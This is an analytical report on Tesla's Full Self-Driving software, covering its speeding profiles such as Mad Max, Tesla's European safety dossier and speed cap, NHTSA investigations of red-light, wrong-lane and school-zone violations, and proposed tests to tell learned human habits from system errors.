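Tesla released Mad Max mode in mid-October 2025 with version 14.1.2. SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention* (2025) reproduces the release note, which an owner posted on 16 October. In it, Tesla promises "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than HURRY". An earlier Mad Max mode had appeared in beta testing in 2018, but Tesla removed it after a public outcry, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation*.

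The note gives no speed in miles per hour and doesn't mention merging. An owner who picks Mad Max knows the car will go faster than in Hurry, but not how far above the limit.

The extra lane changes may follow partly from the extra speed. Suppose a highway has 10 cars per mile, all doing 65 mph. A car at 70 mph catches up with 50 of them an hour, and a car at 80 mph catches up with 150. The faster car would have to change lanes about three times as often, even if Tesla hadn't changed how the software judges gaps.

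Within days, by 24 October, NHTSA was seeking information from Tesla about Mad Max mode (Shepardson, 2025, *US agency acts over reports of Tesla ‘Mad Max’ driver assistance mode*). People had described cars in the mode overtaking aggressively, weaving through traffic and exceeding posted limits (Insurance Business, *Tesla under scrutiny as it slips out 'Mad Max' driving mode*).

NHTSA had only asked for information about the mode, though some headlines called its inquiry an investigation. No defect investigation of the mode appears to have followed. In May 2026 Reuters counted four active NHTSA investigations of FSD and Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system. It described three of them, none of which was about speeding.

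### What the labelers saw

The same Reuters article, which Carrier Management reprinted, has the most detailed inside account of FSD's speeding. The five former labelers who said their superiors gave speeding a low priority also said it appeared regularly in the clips they reviewed, which Reuters didn't see. One said that after Mad Max arrived, labelers regularly saw Teslas exceed the limit by 20 to 30 mph. Another reported a car on FSD going 60 mph in a 25 mph zone.

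The first account is consistent with Tesla having chosen to allow the speeding. People rarely drive 30 mph over the limit, so a network that copied typical drivers wouldn't do it regularly. The labeler also connects the behavior with Mad Max, a setting that Tesla had just introduced. But Tesla may have assigned the labelers more speeding clips because the setting was new. Owners who choose Mad Max may also be the ones most likely to press the accelerator themselves, so drivers may have caused some of the speeding.

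The second case looks different because 60 mph is 2.4 times the limit. Even a 50 percent offset, the most that Tesla later offered in Europe, would have allowed only 37.5 mph, and few human drivers go 60 on an ordinary 25 mph street. More likely, the car had the wrong limit. If it had just left a highway and was still using a 55 mph limit, 60 would have been only slightly over. The wrong limit would then account for most of the excess speed, and a permitted margin for the rest.

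The low priority the labelers describe is also ambiguous. Managers may have neglected a known fault, or they may not have considered speeding a fault because the owner had chosen the setting. Neither suggests that Tesla was working hard to remove speeding from its training clips.

### Tesla's argument for matching traffic

Tesla makes its case most fully in the European safety dossier. European rules on driver assistance restrict several things FSD does, so Tesla asked for five exemptions. The fifth would let FSD raise its maximum speed in certain cases to suit surrounding traffic, "even when this exceeds the detected speed limit".

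The speed limit the software detects isn't always the legal one. If it reads 30 km/h from a sign meant for a side street while surrounding traffic is doing 50, the other drivers are probably right, and the Tesla breaks no law by matching their speed. But when the detected limit is correct and everyone else is speeding, Tesla is asking for permission to let its cars speed too.

Traffic speed often can't show whether other drivers are speeding or the software has the wrong limit. Cars doing 58 on a road that the software takes for a 50 zone could be speeding slightly or driving lawfully in a 60 zone. Because people commonly drive a little too fast, traffic speed is good evidence of a large error in the detected limit but poor evidence of a small one.

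To support the request, Tesla analyzed 708 randomly chosen moments from its European engineering fleet (Study 8 in the dossier). In each, FSD had raised its maximum speed above the detected limit, and the car was driving above that limit on a city street or a controlled-access road such as a motorway. At least one other vehicle was ahead or behind, going the same way. Tesla then excluded moments when either the car's speed or the median speed of surrounding traffic was below 25 km/h, which left 680.

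In 668 of these, or 98 percent, the car was at or below the median speed of the vehicles around it. In the other 12 it was slightly above the median but no faster than the fastest vehicle. According to the dossier's summary, the car was no faster than the fastest vehicle in only 99.9 percent of cases, which would fit a single exception among the original 708, perhaps in one of the low-speed moments.

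If the samples are independent, 680 are enough to put the true share above the median at roughly 1 to 3 percent. But Tesla sampled only moments when the car was already above the detected limit, so the samples can't be used to estimate how often FSD speeds. The result could be the same whether FSD sped for 1 percent of its driving time or 60 percent.

The sample also leaves out empty roads, because another vehicle had to be nearby. Speeding on an empty road would be hard to defend on Tesla's argument, because there is no traffic to match.

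One other vehicle is enough to qualify, in which case the median and fastest speeds are both that vehicle's speed. A car following another can't stay faster than it for long without hitting it or changing lanes. A Tesla doing 80 km/h behind a van doing 81 in a 50 zone would count as a success, although both are at least 30 km/h over the limit. Tesla's stated findings compare the car's speed with that of nearby vehicles, and don't include how far the car was above the limit or how often the detected limit was wrong. Without the error rate for detected limits, nobody can tell how many of the 680 moments were violations.

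Tesla concludes that the function "corrects for incorrect speed limit determination" without excessive speeding. The study supports the narrower claim that FSD rarely drove faster than surrounding traffic when this function had raised its maximum speed. It doesn't test speeding that a driver allows by setting an offset, and the cars weren't using Mad Max, which Tesla doesn't offer in Europe.

### Whether keeping up is safer

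The safety argument for matching traffic depends on differences in speed. In the earlier example of a highway with 10 cars per mile, suppose one car drives at the 65 mph limit while the rest drive 75. Each hour, 100 cars will catch up to it and have to slow down or go around. If it also drives 75, no cars will catch up to it.

The best-known evidence on speed differences and crashes is David Solomon's 1964 study of American rural highways, which found that drivers going far below or far above the average speed were in crashes more often than those close to it. Later researchers objected that many of the slow cars were turning or stopping in traffic, which is dangerous for reasons unrelated to a low cruising speed, and that the speeds before the crashes were often estimates. The evidence that it is dangerous to drive much faster than other traffic has held up better than the evidence that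 it is dangerous to drive somewhat slower.

Speed also makes crashes worse, whatever the other cars are doing. Suppose a driver going 35 mph sees an obstacle about 33 meters ahead, takes a second to react, then brakes at 7 meters per second squared and just manages to stop in time. A car going 45 mph with the same reaction time and braking would hit the obstacle at about 33 mph. A computer may react sooner, which shortens both stopping distances, but the faster car still needs more room to brake.

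To estimate how speed affects crashes on a whole road, researchers often use a rule that Göran Nilsson developed in Sweden, in which fatal crashes rise with about the fourth power of average speed. If average speed rises by 10 percent, the rule predicts about 46 percent more fatal crashes. Later estimates put the exponent lower in towns. The rule describes changes in the speed of all traffic, so it can't be applied directly to one Tesla. But it does show that the flow of traffic isn't safe in itself, because fatal crashes increase when everyone drives faster, even if the differences in speed between cars hardly change.

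Tesla's argument is therefore strongest on a crowded highway, where a single slow car can't change the general speed and many others have to pass it. It is much weaker on a city street, where matching the speed of the car behind does nothing to protect a pedestrian who steps out in front of the Tesla. Study 8 covered both kinds of road, but the dossier's main findings don't separate them.

The number of cars that keep to the speed limit also matters. One such car is an obstacle, but if a fifth of the cars on a single-lane road keep to the limit, nearly all the others get stuck behind them and have to do the same. A large fleet could slow traffic in this way, but if it matches the speed of the cars around it, it helps keep the existing speed in place.

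Tesla could test the claim by comparing crash rates and injuries between profiles and offsets on the same roads, since it presumably knows which setting was active in each collision and for each mile driven. The company doesn't appear to have published such a comparison. Its general figures show fewer major collisions for cars on FSD than for manually driven Teslas, but not whether the cars on FSD would have had even fewer if they had kept to the speed limit.

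### What European regulators decided

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD on 10 April 2026. Instead of the American profiles, the approved European version had a "contextual max speed", which adjusts to the flow of traffic, and an offset that the driver could set as high as 50 percent above the detected limit.

In its explanation of the approval, RDW warns that the European and American versions aren't comparable, but it doesn't discuss speed. RDW's later *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 of its own test runs and says nearly 40,000 Teslas had covered about 24 million kilometers on Dutch roads "without any relevant incidents". RDW doesn't define a relevant incident, and few people would report ordinary speeding as one. The European Transport Safety Council, which opposes EU-wide approval, objects that RDW's test criteria and results aren't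 public, according to SicurAUTO.it's *TAD Tesla (ex FSD)* (2026).

Sweden's Transport Administration disagreed with Tesla, arguing in a letter dated 30 April 2026 that letting automated systems "systematically exceed legal speed limits" could undermine both the law and the safety benefits of automation. It recommended voting against EU-wide approval unless Tesla removed the system's ability to speed. Estonia also had concerns about speed but accepted the system because the driver remains responsible. Denmark's road authority likewise says the driver is responsible for keeping to the limit.

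Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), reports that Tesla justified the offset partly on the grounds that the system may misread the limit and drive too slowly. Tesla also argued that a car keeping strictly to the limit could disrupt traffic when other drivers don't. Traficom accepted that the margin gives the car flexibility but noted that it "also enables intentional speeding". Speeding is very common in Finland, so the agency expected it to be common with the system on.

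On Finnish motorways, however, the system couldn't exceed the national maximum of 120 km/h. Tesla can evidently cap the system's speed at a legal maximum when it chooses to or when a regulator requires it.

Germany's transport minister announced on 6 October that Tesla had agreed, as a compromise, to let its cars exceed the speed limit by at most 10 percent, and RDW approved the change on 3 November, according to Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026). The margin now resets to zero whenever the driver starts the car. In a 30 km/h zone, the old setting allowed up to 45 km/h, according to UA.News' *Tesla limits speeding for driver-assistance system in Europe*, and the new one allows 33. On a French motorway with a limit of 130 km/h, the theoretical maximum falls from 195 to 143.

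The changes, which Tesla requested, also leave the other speed-related functions off by default, though RDW didn't specify which ones. If they include contextual max speed, the function for which Tesla sought the fifth exemption, drivers will have to turn it on. It is also unclear whether the 10 percent cap limits that function or only the offset.

The compromise narrows the disagreement over the standard but doesn't resolve it. Sweden had asked Tesla to remove the ability to speed, and the compromise allows a 10 percent margin above the posted limit. RDW still says the system may use that margin when safety and the flow of traffic require it.

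France's position is uncertain. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish* reports that France has said it won't authorize the system as it stands, while Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026) says the government hasn't made its view public. The EU committee's agenda for 15 December 2026 allows for a vote, and approval requires support from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65 percent of the EU's population. If the committee rejects the system, the Netherlands must withdraw its approval within six months.

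RDW called the new cap a minor change and found no adverse effect on how the car drives. This is evidence about the cause of speeding, because it shows that Tesla could use an ordinary software update to sharply reduce how far the car may exceed the speed limit. A cap outside the network could restrain the car's speed regardless of what the network had learned from speeding drivers.

### School zones without a driver

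A driverless Robotaxi has nobody at the wheel to choose a speed offset or take responsibility for the speed. When Tesla launched the Robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, online videos appeared to show one car using the wrong lane and another speeding, and NHTSA asked the company for information, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Contacts Tesla on Robotaxi Issues Seen in Online Videos* (2025).

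On 23 September 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The agency opened a file on it, DP26010, on 9 October. NHTSA estimates that the file covers about 1,000 Model Y and Cybercab vehicles of the 2026 model year, according to UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools*, which summarizes Electrek's report.

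The evidence so far is slight. The file lists one report to NHTSA's defects office and three from social media, and the petitioner supplied links to three videos, according to AutoSpies' *NHTSA Opens Probe For Tesla Robotaxis Speeding And Ignoring School Zones*. The file lists no crashes or injuries. La Opinión's *Tesla enfrenta nuevas dudas por sus robotaxis en zonas escolares* (2026) reports that the petition isn't yet a formal defect investigation and that NHTSA has until 21 January 2027 to decide whether to open one.

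School zones are difficult because the lower limit often applies only at certain hours or when lights are flashing. Tesla says in its manual for privately owned cars that the screen can show a second, conditional limit, but that the driver must decide whether it is in effect. A Robotaxi's software has to make that decision itself. If it can't do so reliably, the car could speed past a school by mistake, even if its network learned only from people who slow down there.

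Any trouble with speed limits may extend beyond school zones. Tests in Belgium and Denmark suggest that Teslas can have difficulty reading and following speed limits and road signs, according to Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*. Tesla's own European tests had more favorable results. Cars on FSD passed 649 of 652 school-zone tests, which required them to keep to the reduced limit. They did slightly worse with digital speed signs, failing 68 of 3,539 tests. A failure in Tesla's tests meant that the safety driver had to step in to keep the car safe or legal, which a driver might not bother to do if the car was only a few kilometers per hour over the limit.

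The Robotaxis could be copying human drivers, who also speed near schools, or Tesla could have allowed the cars a margin above the limit. If a Robotaxi passes the same school at the same speed whether or not the lower limit is in effect, it probably isn't recognizing the limit. If it slows down when the zone is active, but only to the speed of other cars, it is more likely to be copying them or following a rule to match traffic. Three videos are too few to tell which explanation is right.

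### Merging

There is little evidence on merging. The reports about Mad Max mention weaving and aggressive overtaking, but no independent study appears to have measured how often FSD forces its way into a gap. The labelers' accounts in the Reuters article don't mention merging.

Tesla's European tests included 829 highway entries, and the car passed 827 of them. The testers were willing to fail it elsewhere, as they did on 51 of 861 highway exits and 191 of 2,707 stop-sign tests. But the highway entries came from only six fixed routes, which Tesla drove 611 times in all, so they probably represent about a dozen ramps at most. The results show that FSD can usually join a highway without the safety driver stepping in, but they don't show how it behaves on unfamiliar ramps in heavy American traffic, or when an owner has chosen Mad Max.

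For lane changes in general, according to the dossier, cars on FSD had 99 percent fewer minor collisions on highways and 95 percent fewer on other roads than Teslas that people drove with the usual safety features. On those other roads, where FSD made 214 million lane changes, automatic emergency braking was also 79 percent less common.

Differences this large call for some caution. Across all driving, Tesla found 48 to 59 percent fewer minor collisions with FSD, not 99 percent. FSD may be exceptionally good at changing lanes, but the counting method could also explain part of the gap. For example, if Tesla's software counts any crossing of a lane line as a lane change, it would include people who skid or swerve just before a crash.

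Even accurate figures of this kind would miss most aggressive merging. When a Tesla squeezes into a small gap, the driver behind has to brake. If that driver brakes in time, there is no collision, and the Tesla has no reason to brake hard. A car could therefore score very well on both measures because other drivers keep making room for it.

A better measure would be how much the car behind has to slow down in the few seconds after the Tesla moves over. FSD's cameras cover the rear, so Tesla could estimate this for its own cars, with FSD on and off. It would also need to record how often the car abandons a merge and waits, since a system that never merges in heavy traffic would score well.

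Full Self-Driving plausibly copied assertive merging from human drivers, because people do it all the time and a network has to learn from someone how small a gap to accept. The law gives less guidance on merging than on speed. Drivers must generally give way when they change lanes, but no sign states the smallest legal gap, so a grader could easily approve a forceful merge as confident driving. Tesla's promise of more frequent lane changes in Mad Max is evidence of a design choice, but it doesn't cover how much room the car leaves.

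### Telling a profile from a habit

If each profile only changed the maximum speed, its effect would be easy to separate from habits copied from human drivers. The network would output a speed, and ordinary code would reduce it if it exceeded the profile's maximum. But Tesla hasn't explained how the profiles work, and it could have built them in other ways.

Suppose Tesla has 1,000 clips from open highways with a 65 mph limit. The driver goes about 65 mph in 300 of them, about 72 in 500 and about 82 in 200. A network that always takes the most common action would drive at 72. Now suppose Tesla labels the 200 fastest clips "Mad Max" and gives the network the label along with the video. In the earlier notation, the policy changes from π(a|s) to π(a|s, c), where c is the profile. With the "Mad Max" label, the car would drive at 82.

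The car would then be speeding because it copied what 200 drivers did. Tesla and the owner would also have permitted the speeding, Tesla by choosing those drivers as models and the owner by choosing the profile. Removing the profile would stop the car from driving at 82, but it would still drive at 72 because most of the other drivers did.

Tesla could also have trained each profile with different rewards, for example by penalizing lost time more heavily in Mad Max. The network could then learn to speed without copying human drivers. A passenger couldn't tell this design from the other two.

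An owner could get better evidence by driving the same empty stretch of road in each profile, with the offset at zero, and recording the speed. If the car kept exceeding a correctly detected limit in every profile, the choice of profile wouldn't explain it, though a hidden margin in Tesla's code still might. If the speed rose with each step from Sloth to Mad Max, the profile would clearly affect speed, but the owner still wouldn't know whether Tesla had trained the faster profiles on faster drivers.

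In Study 8, FSD drove faster than the median speed of surrounding traffic in only 2 percent of cases, which hints that it wasn't simply copying that traffic. A car that chose its speed as its neighbors did should exceed their median about half the time. Either some limit was holding FSD back or it was often stuck behind another vehicle, and Tesla's figures don't separate the two explanations.

The new European cap could provide a clearer test, because code can limit the car's speed without changing what the network has learned. Suppose the network has learned to drive at 60 in a 50 zone, and the car may now do at most 55. On open roads, its speeds should then bunch just below 55. If the network had learned to keep to the limit, the speeds should gather around 50 and rarely reach 55. Tesla has to report to RDW every month on the system's operation and safety, so the authority could ask for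 those speeds.

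## Red lights and opposing lanes: what the federal investigation shows

FSD has settings that allow speeding, but none that allow running red lights or driving on the wrong side of the road. When it does either, it has probably copied a human driver or made a mistake. NHTSA is investigating both violations and hasn't said which explanation it favors.

NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE25012, the first formal stage of a defect investigation, on 7 October 2025. It covers every Tesla equipped with FSD (Supervised) or FSD (Beta), an estimated 2,882,566 cars. The agency wants to establish how often FSD's maneuvers break traffic law, in what range of situations, and how much danger they pose to people.

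### What the 58 reports describe

The opening summary counts 58 incidents, from 44 complaints, 11 crash reports and 3 media reports. Tesla filed the crash reports under a 2021 NHTSA standing order that requires carmakers to report crashes that happen with a Level 2 system on. The media reports are articles in MotorTrend, Business Insider and Forbes that NHTSA links to. The incidents involved 14 crashes and 23 injuries, with no deaths.

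| Alleged violation | Complaints | Crash reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering on red, or failing to stop or stay stopped | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering an opposing lane, or turning into a road the wrong way | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| All reports in the opening summary | 44 | 11 | 3 |

The three types come to 25, 22 and 11 reports, and their sum matches the overall total of 58 by coincidence. NHTSA warns that the numbers overlap because some people complained of more than one failure. The crash reports in the first three rows add up to 12, so at least one crash appears under two types. The complaints add up to 42, so at least two of the 44 must concern something else.

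Misuse of turn lanes is the least reported type of violation and probably the least alarming, yet it accounts for 4 of the 11 crash reports. Entering an opposing lane accounts for 2, possibly because drivers usually steered back in time or the lane was usually empty.

### The red-light crashes and Joppa

In each of the six red-light crashes, a Tesla with FSD on entered an intersection on a red light and collided with other vehicles. People were hurt in four of the crashes. In at least some of the red-light incidents, the car apparently stopped completely, then started moving again while the light was still red.

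This doesn't look much like ordinary human red-light running, in which drivers mostly enter just after the yellow ends. A driver who has stopped has already decided to obey the light. But drivers do stop and then go on red when they turn right, which is legal at most American junctions. A network that learned this from careful drivers could wrongly do the same in a lane that goes straight. That alone wouldn't explain a collision, because people who turn on red wait for a gap. The car would also have to have missed or misjudged the crossing traffic. If it had instead mistaken another lane's green light for its own, it might have predicted that the crossing traffic would stop.

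The complaints describe more varied behavior than the crashes do. NHTSA groups together cars that didn't stay stopped, cars that didn't stop fully, and cars that failed to detect the light correctly and show it on the screen. The second group could include rolling right turns on red, a common human habit that FSD could easily have copied. Showing the wrong light on the screen isn't a traffic violation, though it may warn of one.

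Several of the incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland. Before opening the case, NHTSA looked into them with the Maryland Transportation Authority and the State Police, and concluded that the problem might be repeatable. The agency understands that Tesla has since "taken action to address the issue at this intersection", but it doesn't say what Tesla did or how many incidents there were.

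The repeated violations at one junction in Joppa are the best public evidence that some of the red-light violations are mistakes. If FSD had learned to run red lights from people, it should do so at many junctions where people do, and repeated violations at one junction would need a special explanation. More likely, something about the junction caused the errors, such as a signal mounted at an odd angle or a map that assigned the lane to the wrong light. Human drivers may also often run the red light there, but a network would need many clips of that junction, or of similar ones, to learn such a local habit.

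Knowing how Tesla fixed the problem would help settle the question. If engineers corrected the map and the violations stopped, the map was at least part of the cause. If they retrained the network on clips from the junction, the fix would be consistent with either explanation. They could also have added an instruction that applies only at that junction, which would suppress the violation there whatever its cause but leave the same fault in place at similar junctions.

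### Opposing lanes and turn lanes

The 22 reports about opposing lanes cover maneuvers that probably have different causes. In some, the car entered the opposing lanes during or just after a turn. People often cut the corner on a left turn and briefly clip the lane where oncoming cars wait, so a Tesla that did this could be copying them. People rarely finish the turn on the wrong side and keep going. A car that does so more likely came out of the turn at a bad angle and was trained on few examples of how to recover.

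Other cars crossed double-yellow lines while driving straight. NHTSA doesn't specify in its summary whether they were avoiding anything. If a delivery van was blocking the lane, the network may have copied what sensible drivers do, which Elluswamy defends in his puddle example, but if the lane was clear, the car made a mistake. In some of the reports, the car appears to have changed lanes into oncoming traffic with little notice to the driver. That is hard to reconcile with a visible obstacle, because an attentive driver would have expected the car to go around it.

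The remaining cars tried to turn the wrong way onto a road, past signs forbidding it. Of the violations, these are the least likely to have been copied from human drivers. People who do this are usually lost, confused or drunk, and clips of them should be rare in Tesla's data and easy for a grader to reject. A missed sign or an out-of-date route is a better explanation.

Misuse of turn lanes is the type of violation most likely to have been learned from human drivers. Drivers who find themselves in a left-turn lane by mistake often go straight anyway, and impatient ones use an empty turn lane to get past a queue. Graders might not notice either maneuver unless they checked the arrows on the road. But the car would do the same thing if it misread a worn arrow or if its map had the lanes wrong.

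### How much time the driver has

NHTSA accepts that the driver of a Level 2 car is responsible for supervising it. Its investigation focuses on whether some of FSD's maneuvers, whatever their cause, "forestall the driver's supervision when they are unexpectedly performed", meaning that an attentive driver would have too little warning or time to stop the car from breaking the law.

Rough arithmetic shows why this is difficult. A Tesla approaching a red light at 40 mph has to start braking about 53 meters before the line to stop comfortably, at 3 meters per second squared. A driver who takes one second to react and then brakes hard, at 7 meters per second squared, needs about 41 meters. If the car hasn't begun to slow at the 53-meter mark, the driver has roughly 12 meters, or 0.7 seconds, to conclude that it won't. A driver who intervenes earlier will avoid the risk, but will also take over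 at many lights where the car would have stopped.

A car that moves off from a standstill gives the driver a little more time to react. At a moderate 2 meters per second squared, it covers six meters in about two and a half seconds. If the crossing traffic passes six meters beyond the stop line, a driver who brakes after a second and a half stops about three meters short of it. A driver who was checking a mirror and needs one more second is already in its path. There may be even less time on a two-way road, where a car in the middle of its lane has about 90 centimeters to spare on each side. If it moves sideways toward oncoming traffic at one meter per second, it crosses the center line in under a second.

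Some people complained that FSD gave no warning of what it was about to do as it approached a red light. Tesla didn't immediately comment when the case opened, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ Faces Another Federal Safety Probe* (2025). Its general defense is that it has repeatedly told drivers that the car can't drive itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times, according to the Associated Press's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026). That defense is fair if the driver was asleep or looking at a phone, but it doesn't help a driver who was watching the road and had 0.7 seconds to react.

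Drivers mostly report what surprises or frightens them, so the complaints probably contain a larger share of mistakes, and a smaller share of habits copied from human drivers, than FSD's driving as a whole.

### The letter and Tesla's answers

On 3 December 2025, NHTSA sent Tesla a formal request for information. By then it had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports, a total of 80, up from the original 58. Ott compares the 62 complaints with the earlier total of 58 incidents, but there were 44 complaints in October, so complaints rose by 18 in eight weeks.

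The letter contains eleven requests. Several cover how many cars have FSD, how many miles they drove each month, and how many of those miles they drove with FSD on. Others cover every complaint, lawsuit and internal report that Tesla knows of, with the software and map versions in use at the time. Tesla must also list the warnings FSD gives when it is about to break the law, describe its own tests, explain each software change related to the problem, and say whether it intends to issue a recall.

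NHTSA asks for the most detail about crashes. For each one, it requests a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline must include what the system perceived, such as the state of the signal, the signs and the lane markings, and whether those perceptions were accurate and matched the map. It must also include the path the system planned, what it showed the driver, and when the driver steered, braked or accelerated. The agency also asks for Tesla's view of the causes and of whether an attentive driver could have intervened.

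NHTSA didn't mention training data or human demonstrations in any of its eleven requests. Tesla may still have to discuss them, because retraining the network on new clips would count as a software change if it was meant to stop a violation. But NHTSA didn't ask how often the drivers in Tesla's recordings ran red lights or crossed into opposing lanes. Its requests fit an investigation of what FSD does and whether the driver can stop it, and the agency can investigate both without knowing where the behavior came from.

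The answers were due on 19 January 2026. A week before the deadline, Tesla asked for more time on ten of the eleven requests, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). Its staff had searched the company's records for words that people might use to describe a traffic violation. The search returned many irrelevant results, and staff still had to read 8,313 records manually, at about 300 a day. For the detailed requests, Tesla expected to process only ten incidents a week, so the 80 reports that NHTSA already had would take eight weeks.

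NHTSA moved the deadline to 23 February and then granted three more partial extensions. Tesla got until 9 March to supply vehicle data and video for each incident, and until 13 April for its tests and software changes. The last extension, on 20 March, let Tesla deliver the crash timelines in stages up to 17 April. If the data for a crash didn't exist, Tesla would write an account of the crash instead.

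The March agreement on tests and software changes limits those answers to FSD (Supervised). Tesla dropped the Beta label with version 12.3.3, so the answers leave out its records for version 11, whose hand-written rules would make the most useful comparison. NHTSA may get some of that information through its other requests, which still cover both FSD Beta and FSD (Supervised).

Tesla's answers don't appear to be public. Tesla can ask NHTSA to keep business information confidential, but must then supply a redacted version. As of December 2026, NHTSA doesn't appear to have announced closing the case, moving it to the next stage or obtaining a recall. But there is little public record of the case after March 2026, so its current status is uncertain.

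News reports of an escalation in March 2026 concern a different investigation, PE24031, which NHTSA opened on 17 October 2024 to examine how FSD performs in reduced visibility. Marquette (2026), in *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*, reports that on 19 March, after nine incidents, one of them fatal, the agency announced it had upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the second stage of a defect investigation. According to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*, an update Tesla made to address the visibility problem might have prevented only three of the nine crashes.

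The red-light case was still open the following day, when NHTSA granted Tesla its last known extension. The visibility case took 17 months to reach the second stage, so 14 months without a public decision on red lights is not evidence that NHTSA has lost interest or found nothing wrong.

### The same failures before version 12

FSD already had some of these problems in February 2023, when hand-written rules still made most of its decisions. The recall that month covered cars that failed to stop completely at stop signs, went straight from turn-only lanes, entered junctions on a steady yellow light without due caution, and responded poorly to changes in the speed limit.

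The turn-lane fault is almost the same as the one in the current investigation. Version 11 could hardly have learned it by imitation, so FSD can misuse a turn lane without copying human drivers. The current fault may still have a different cause. Tesla fixed the recalled cars with a software update, but any corrected rules were lost when version 12 replaced the code, and the network had to learn about turn lanes from examples.

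The recall is less informative about the other violations. Entering an intersection on a steady yellow light is legal in many states and often sensible, and it is very different from setting off at a red light. The recall notice doesn't mention opposing lanes, but this doesn't prove that version 11 stayed out of them. The recall covered about an eighth as many cars as the current investigation, so rare failures had fewer chances to appear.

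Failures at railroad crossings also began before version 12 reached customers. In September 2025, NHTSA told NBC News that it had raised the subject with Tesla, according to Bloomberg Law's *NHTSA Raises Issue of Tesla FSD Failing at Rail Crossings* (2025). Six drivers described problems to NBC, and four supplied videos. NBC found seven more videos online, showing mishaps from June 2023 to August 2025. A test rider in a robotaxi also said the Tesla employee in the front seat had to intervene at a crossing.

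Version 12 reached its first customer in January 2024, so the earliest of these failures can't be habits learned from human drivers. The later ones could be, since some drivers do hurry across when the lights start to flash or weave around a lowered gate. A car copying them should speed up or steer around the gate. If the car failed to notice the signal, it would approach at a steady speed and brake late or not at all. Learning to cross safely is also harder than learning to handle traffic lights because Tesla has fewer examples to collect, as many commuters go months without meeting a train.

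NHTSA's opening summary mentions railroad crossings only as a place where similar behavior might arise. The December letter includes violations at crossings in the alleged defect, and Tesla must mark every incident that happened at one.

### Traffic lights in Tesla's European tests

The largest published count of FSD's results at traffic lights comes from the fixed-route tests (Study 7) in Tesla's European safety dossier. Between June and November 2025, cars on FSD went through 34,024 traffic-light tests in six cities and failed 846, or about one in 40. Tesla drove the routes 611 times, with an average of about 1.4 traffic-light failures per run. Most runs lasted between an hour and an hour and a half.

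A failure means only that the safety driver took over, so this isn't a count of red lights that FSD ran. The car may have been about to enter on red, or it may have braked for no reason at a green light with traffic close behind. The safety driver presumably stopped many violations before they happened.

However, even a small share of red-light violations among the failures would matter. If the car was about to enter on red in only a tenth of the failures, that happened about once in every 400 traffic-light tests. At that rate, a person who passed 20 lights a day would enter on red about every three weeks. Few careful drivers do so nearly that often, so copying them could explain only a small part of the rate. Tesla could quickly settle how many failures involved red lights by publishing the reason for each takeover.

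Failure rates at traffic lights also varied by location. Tesla divides its daytime results into six groups, apparently one for each city, and the rates range from 0.6 to 4.1 percent. This spread is consistent with some signals being harder to interpret than others. Local driving habits differ too, but Tesla says it didn't train the system on any of these routes. In rain, the cars failed 66 of 3,312 tests, or 2 percent, slightly below the overall rate of 2.5 percent, so poor visibility doesn't seem to be the main cause, at least in moderate rain.

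Tesla doesn't report how people performed on the same routes, so the study can't show whether FSD is better or worse at traffic lights than a human driver. The study also has no category for railroad crossings. The closest categories are yielding to trams, where the cars passed all 1,181 tests, and "dynamic barrier", where they failed 3 of 339. Tesla doesn't define "dynamic barrier", so it may or may not include the gates at a railroad crossing.

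### Why the reports give no rate

Fifty-eight reports from 2.88 million cars is about one for every 50,000 cars, but this figure doesn't measure how often FSD breaks traffic laws. Many owners hardly use FSD, and most people who see it break a traffic law never tell the government. Two people may also report the same incident, and in its December letter NHTSA tells Tesla to count such reports separately.

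Publicity also affects the numbers. Some of the 18 complaints that arrived between October and December may describe new incidents, and others may come from people who learned of NHTSA's interest from the news. Tesla also released version 14 in October, so an increase in complaints could reflect worse driving, more driving or more publicity.

The law requires crash reports, so they should be more complete, but NHTSA (2025) is separately examining delays in Tesla's crash reporting and whether the company has left out earlier incidents or required data. Outsiders can't sort the crashes by cause, since Tesla blacks out almost everything in the public copies, according to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*.

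The share of violations that people report is unknown. If NHTSA's 25 red-light reports were all the violations in the 700 million non-highway miles that FSD covered in North America in 2025, there would be one every 28 million miles, which would be excellent driving. If people reported one violation in a thousand, there would be one every 28,000 miles, or roughly one every two years for a typical American driver. The reports and the mileage don't cover exactly the same period, but the resulting error is small compared with a thousandfold uncertainty in the reporting rate.

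NHTSA can use the mileage it requested to calculate reports per mile, but not violations per red light. Tesla's keyword search of its records will miss any violation that nobody described. NHTSA comes closest to asking for a true rate in its tenth request, where it asks Tesla to explain how consistently the system obeys the traffic laws in question. Tesla could answer with a brief assurance or with a count from its fleet.

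### A test that would separate copying from error

Such a count would cover every red light that a car on FSD could have run, and would separate cars that entered just after the yellow ended from cars that stopped and then drove through the red. It would also have to include cases where the software planned to enter but the driver braked first. Otherwise the count would credit FSD for stops that the driver made.

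The same count for careful human drivers at the same junctions would provide the comparison. Tesla has suitable drivers in Europe, where trained operators have driven almost two million miles by hand to record what the dossier calls "high-quality, labeled training data". If these operators never set off on red and FSD sometimes does, FSD didn't learn this from them. In the United States, Tesla could use customers with clean driving records, driving with FSD off.

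The amount of data needed isn't large for a company with Tesla's fleet. Suppose careful drivers move off on red once in 100,000 opportunities and FSD does it three times as often. With a million opportunities each, careful drivers would do it about 10 times and FSD about 30 times, a difference too large to blame on chance. If cars on FSD meet one red light every two miles, they meet a million in about a day.

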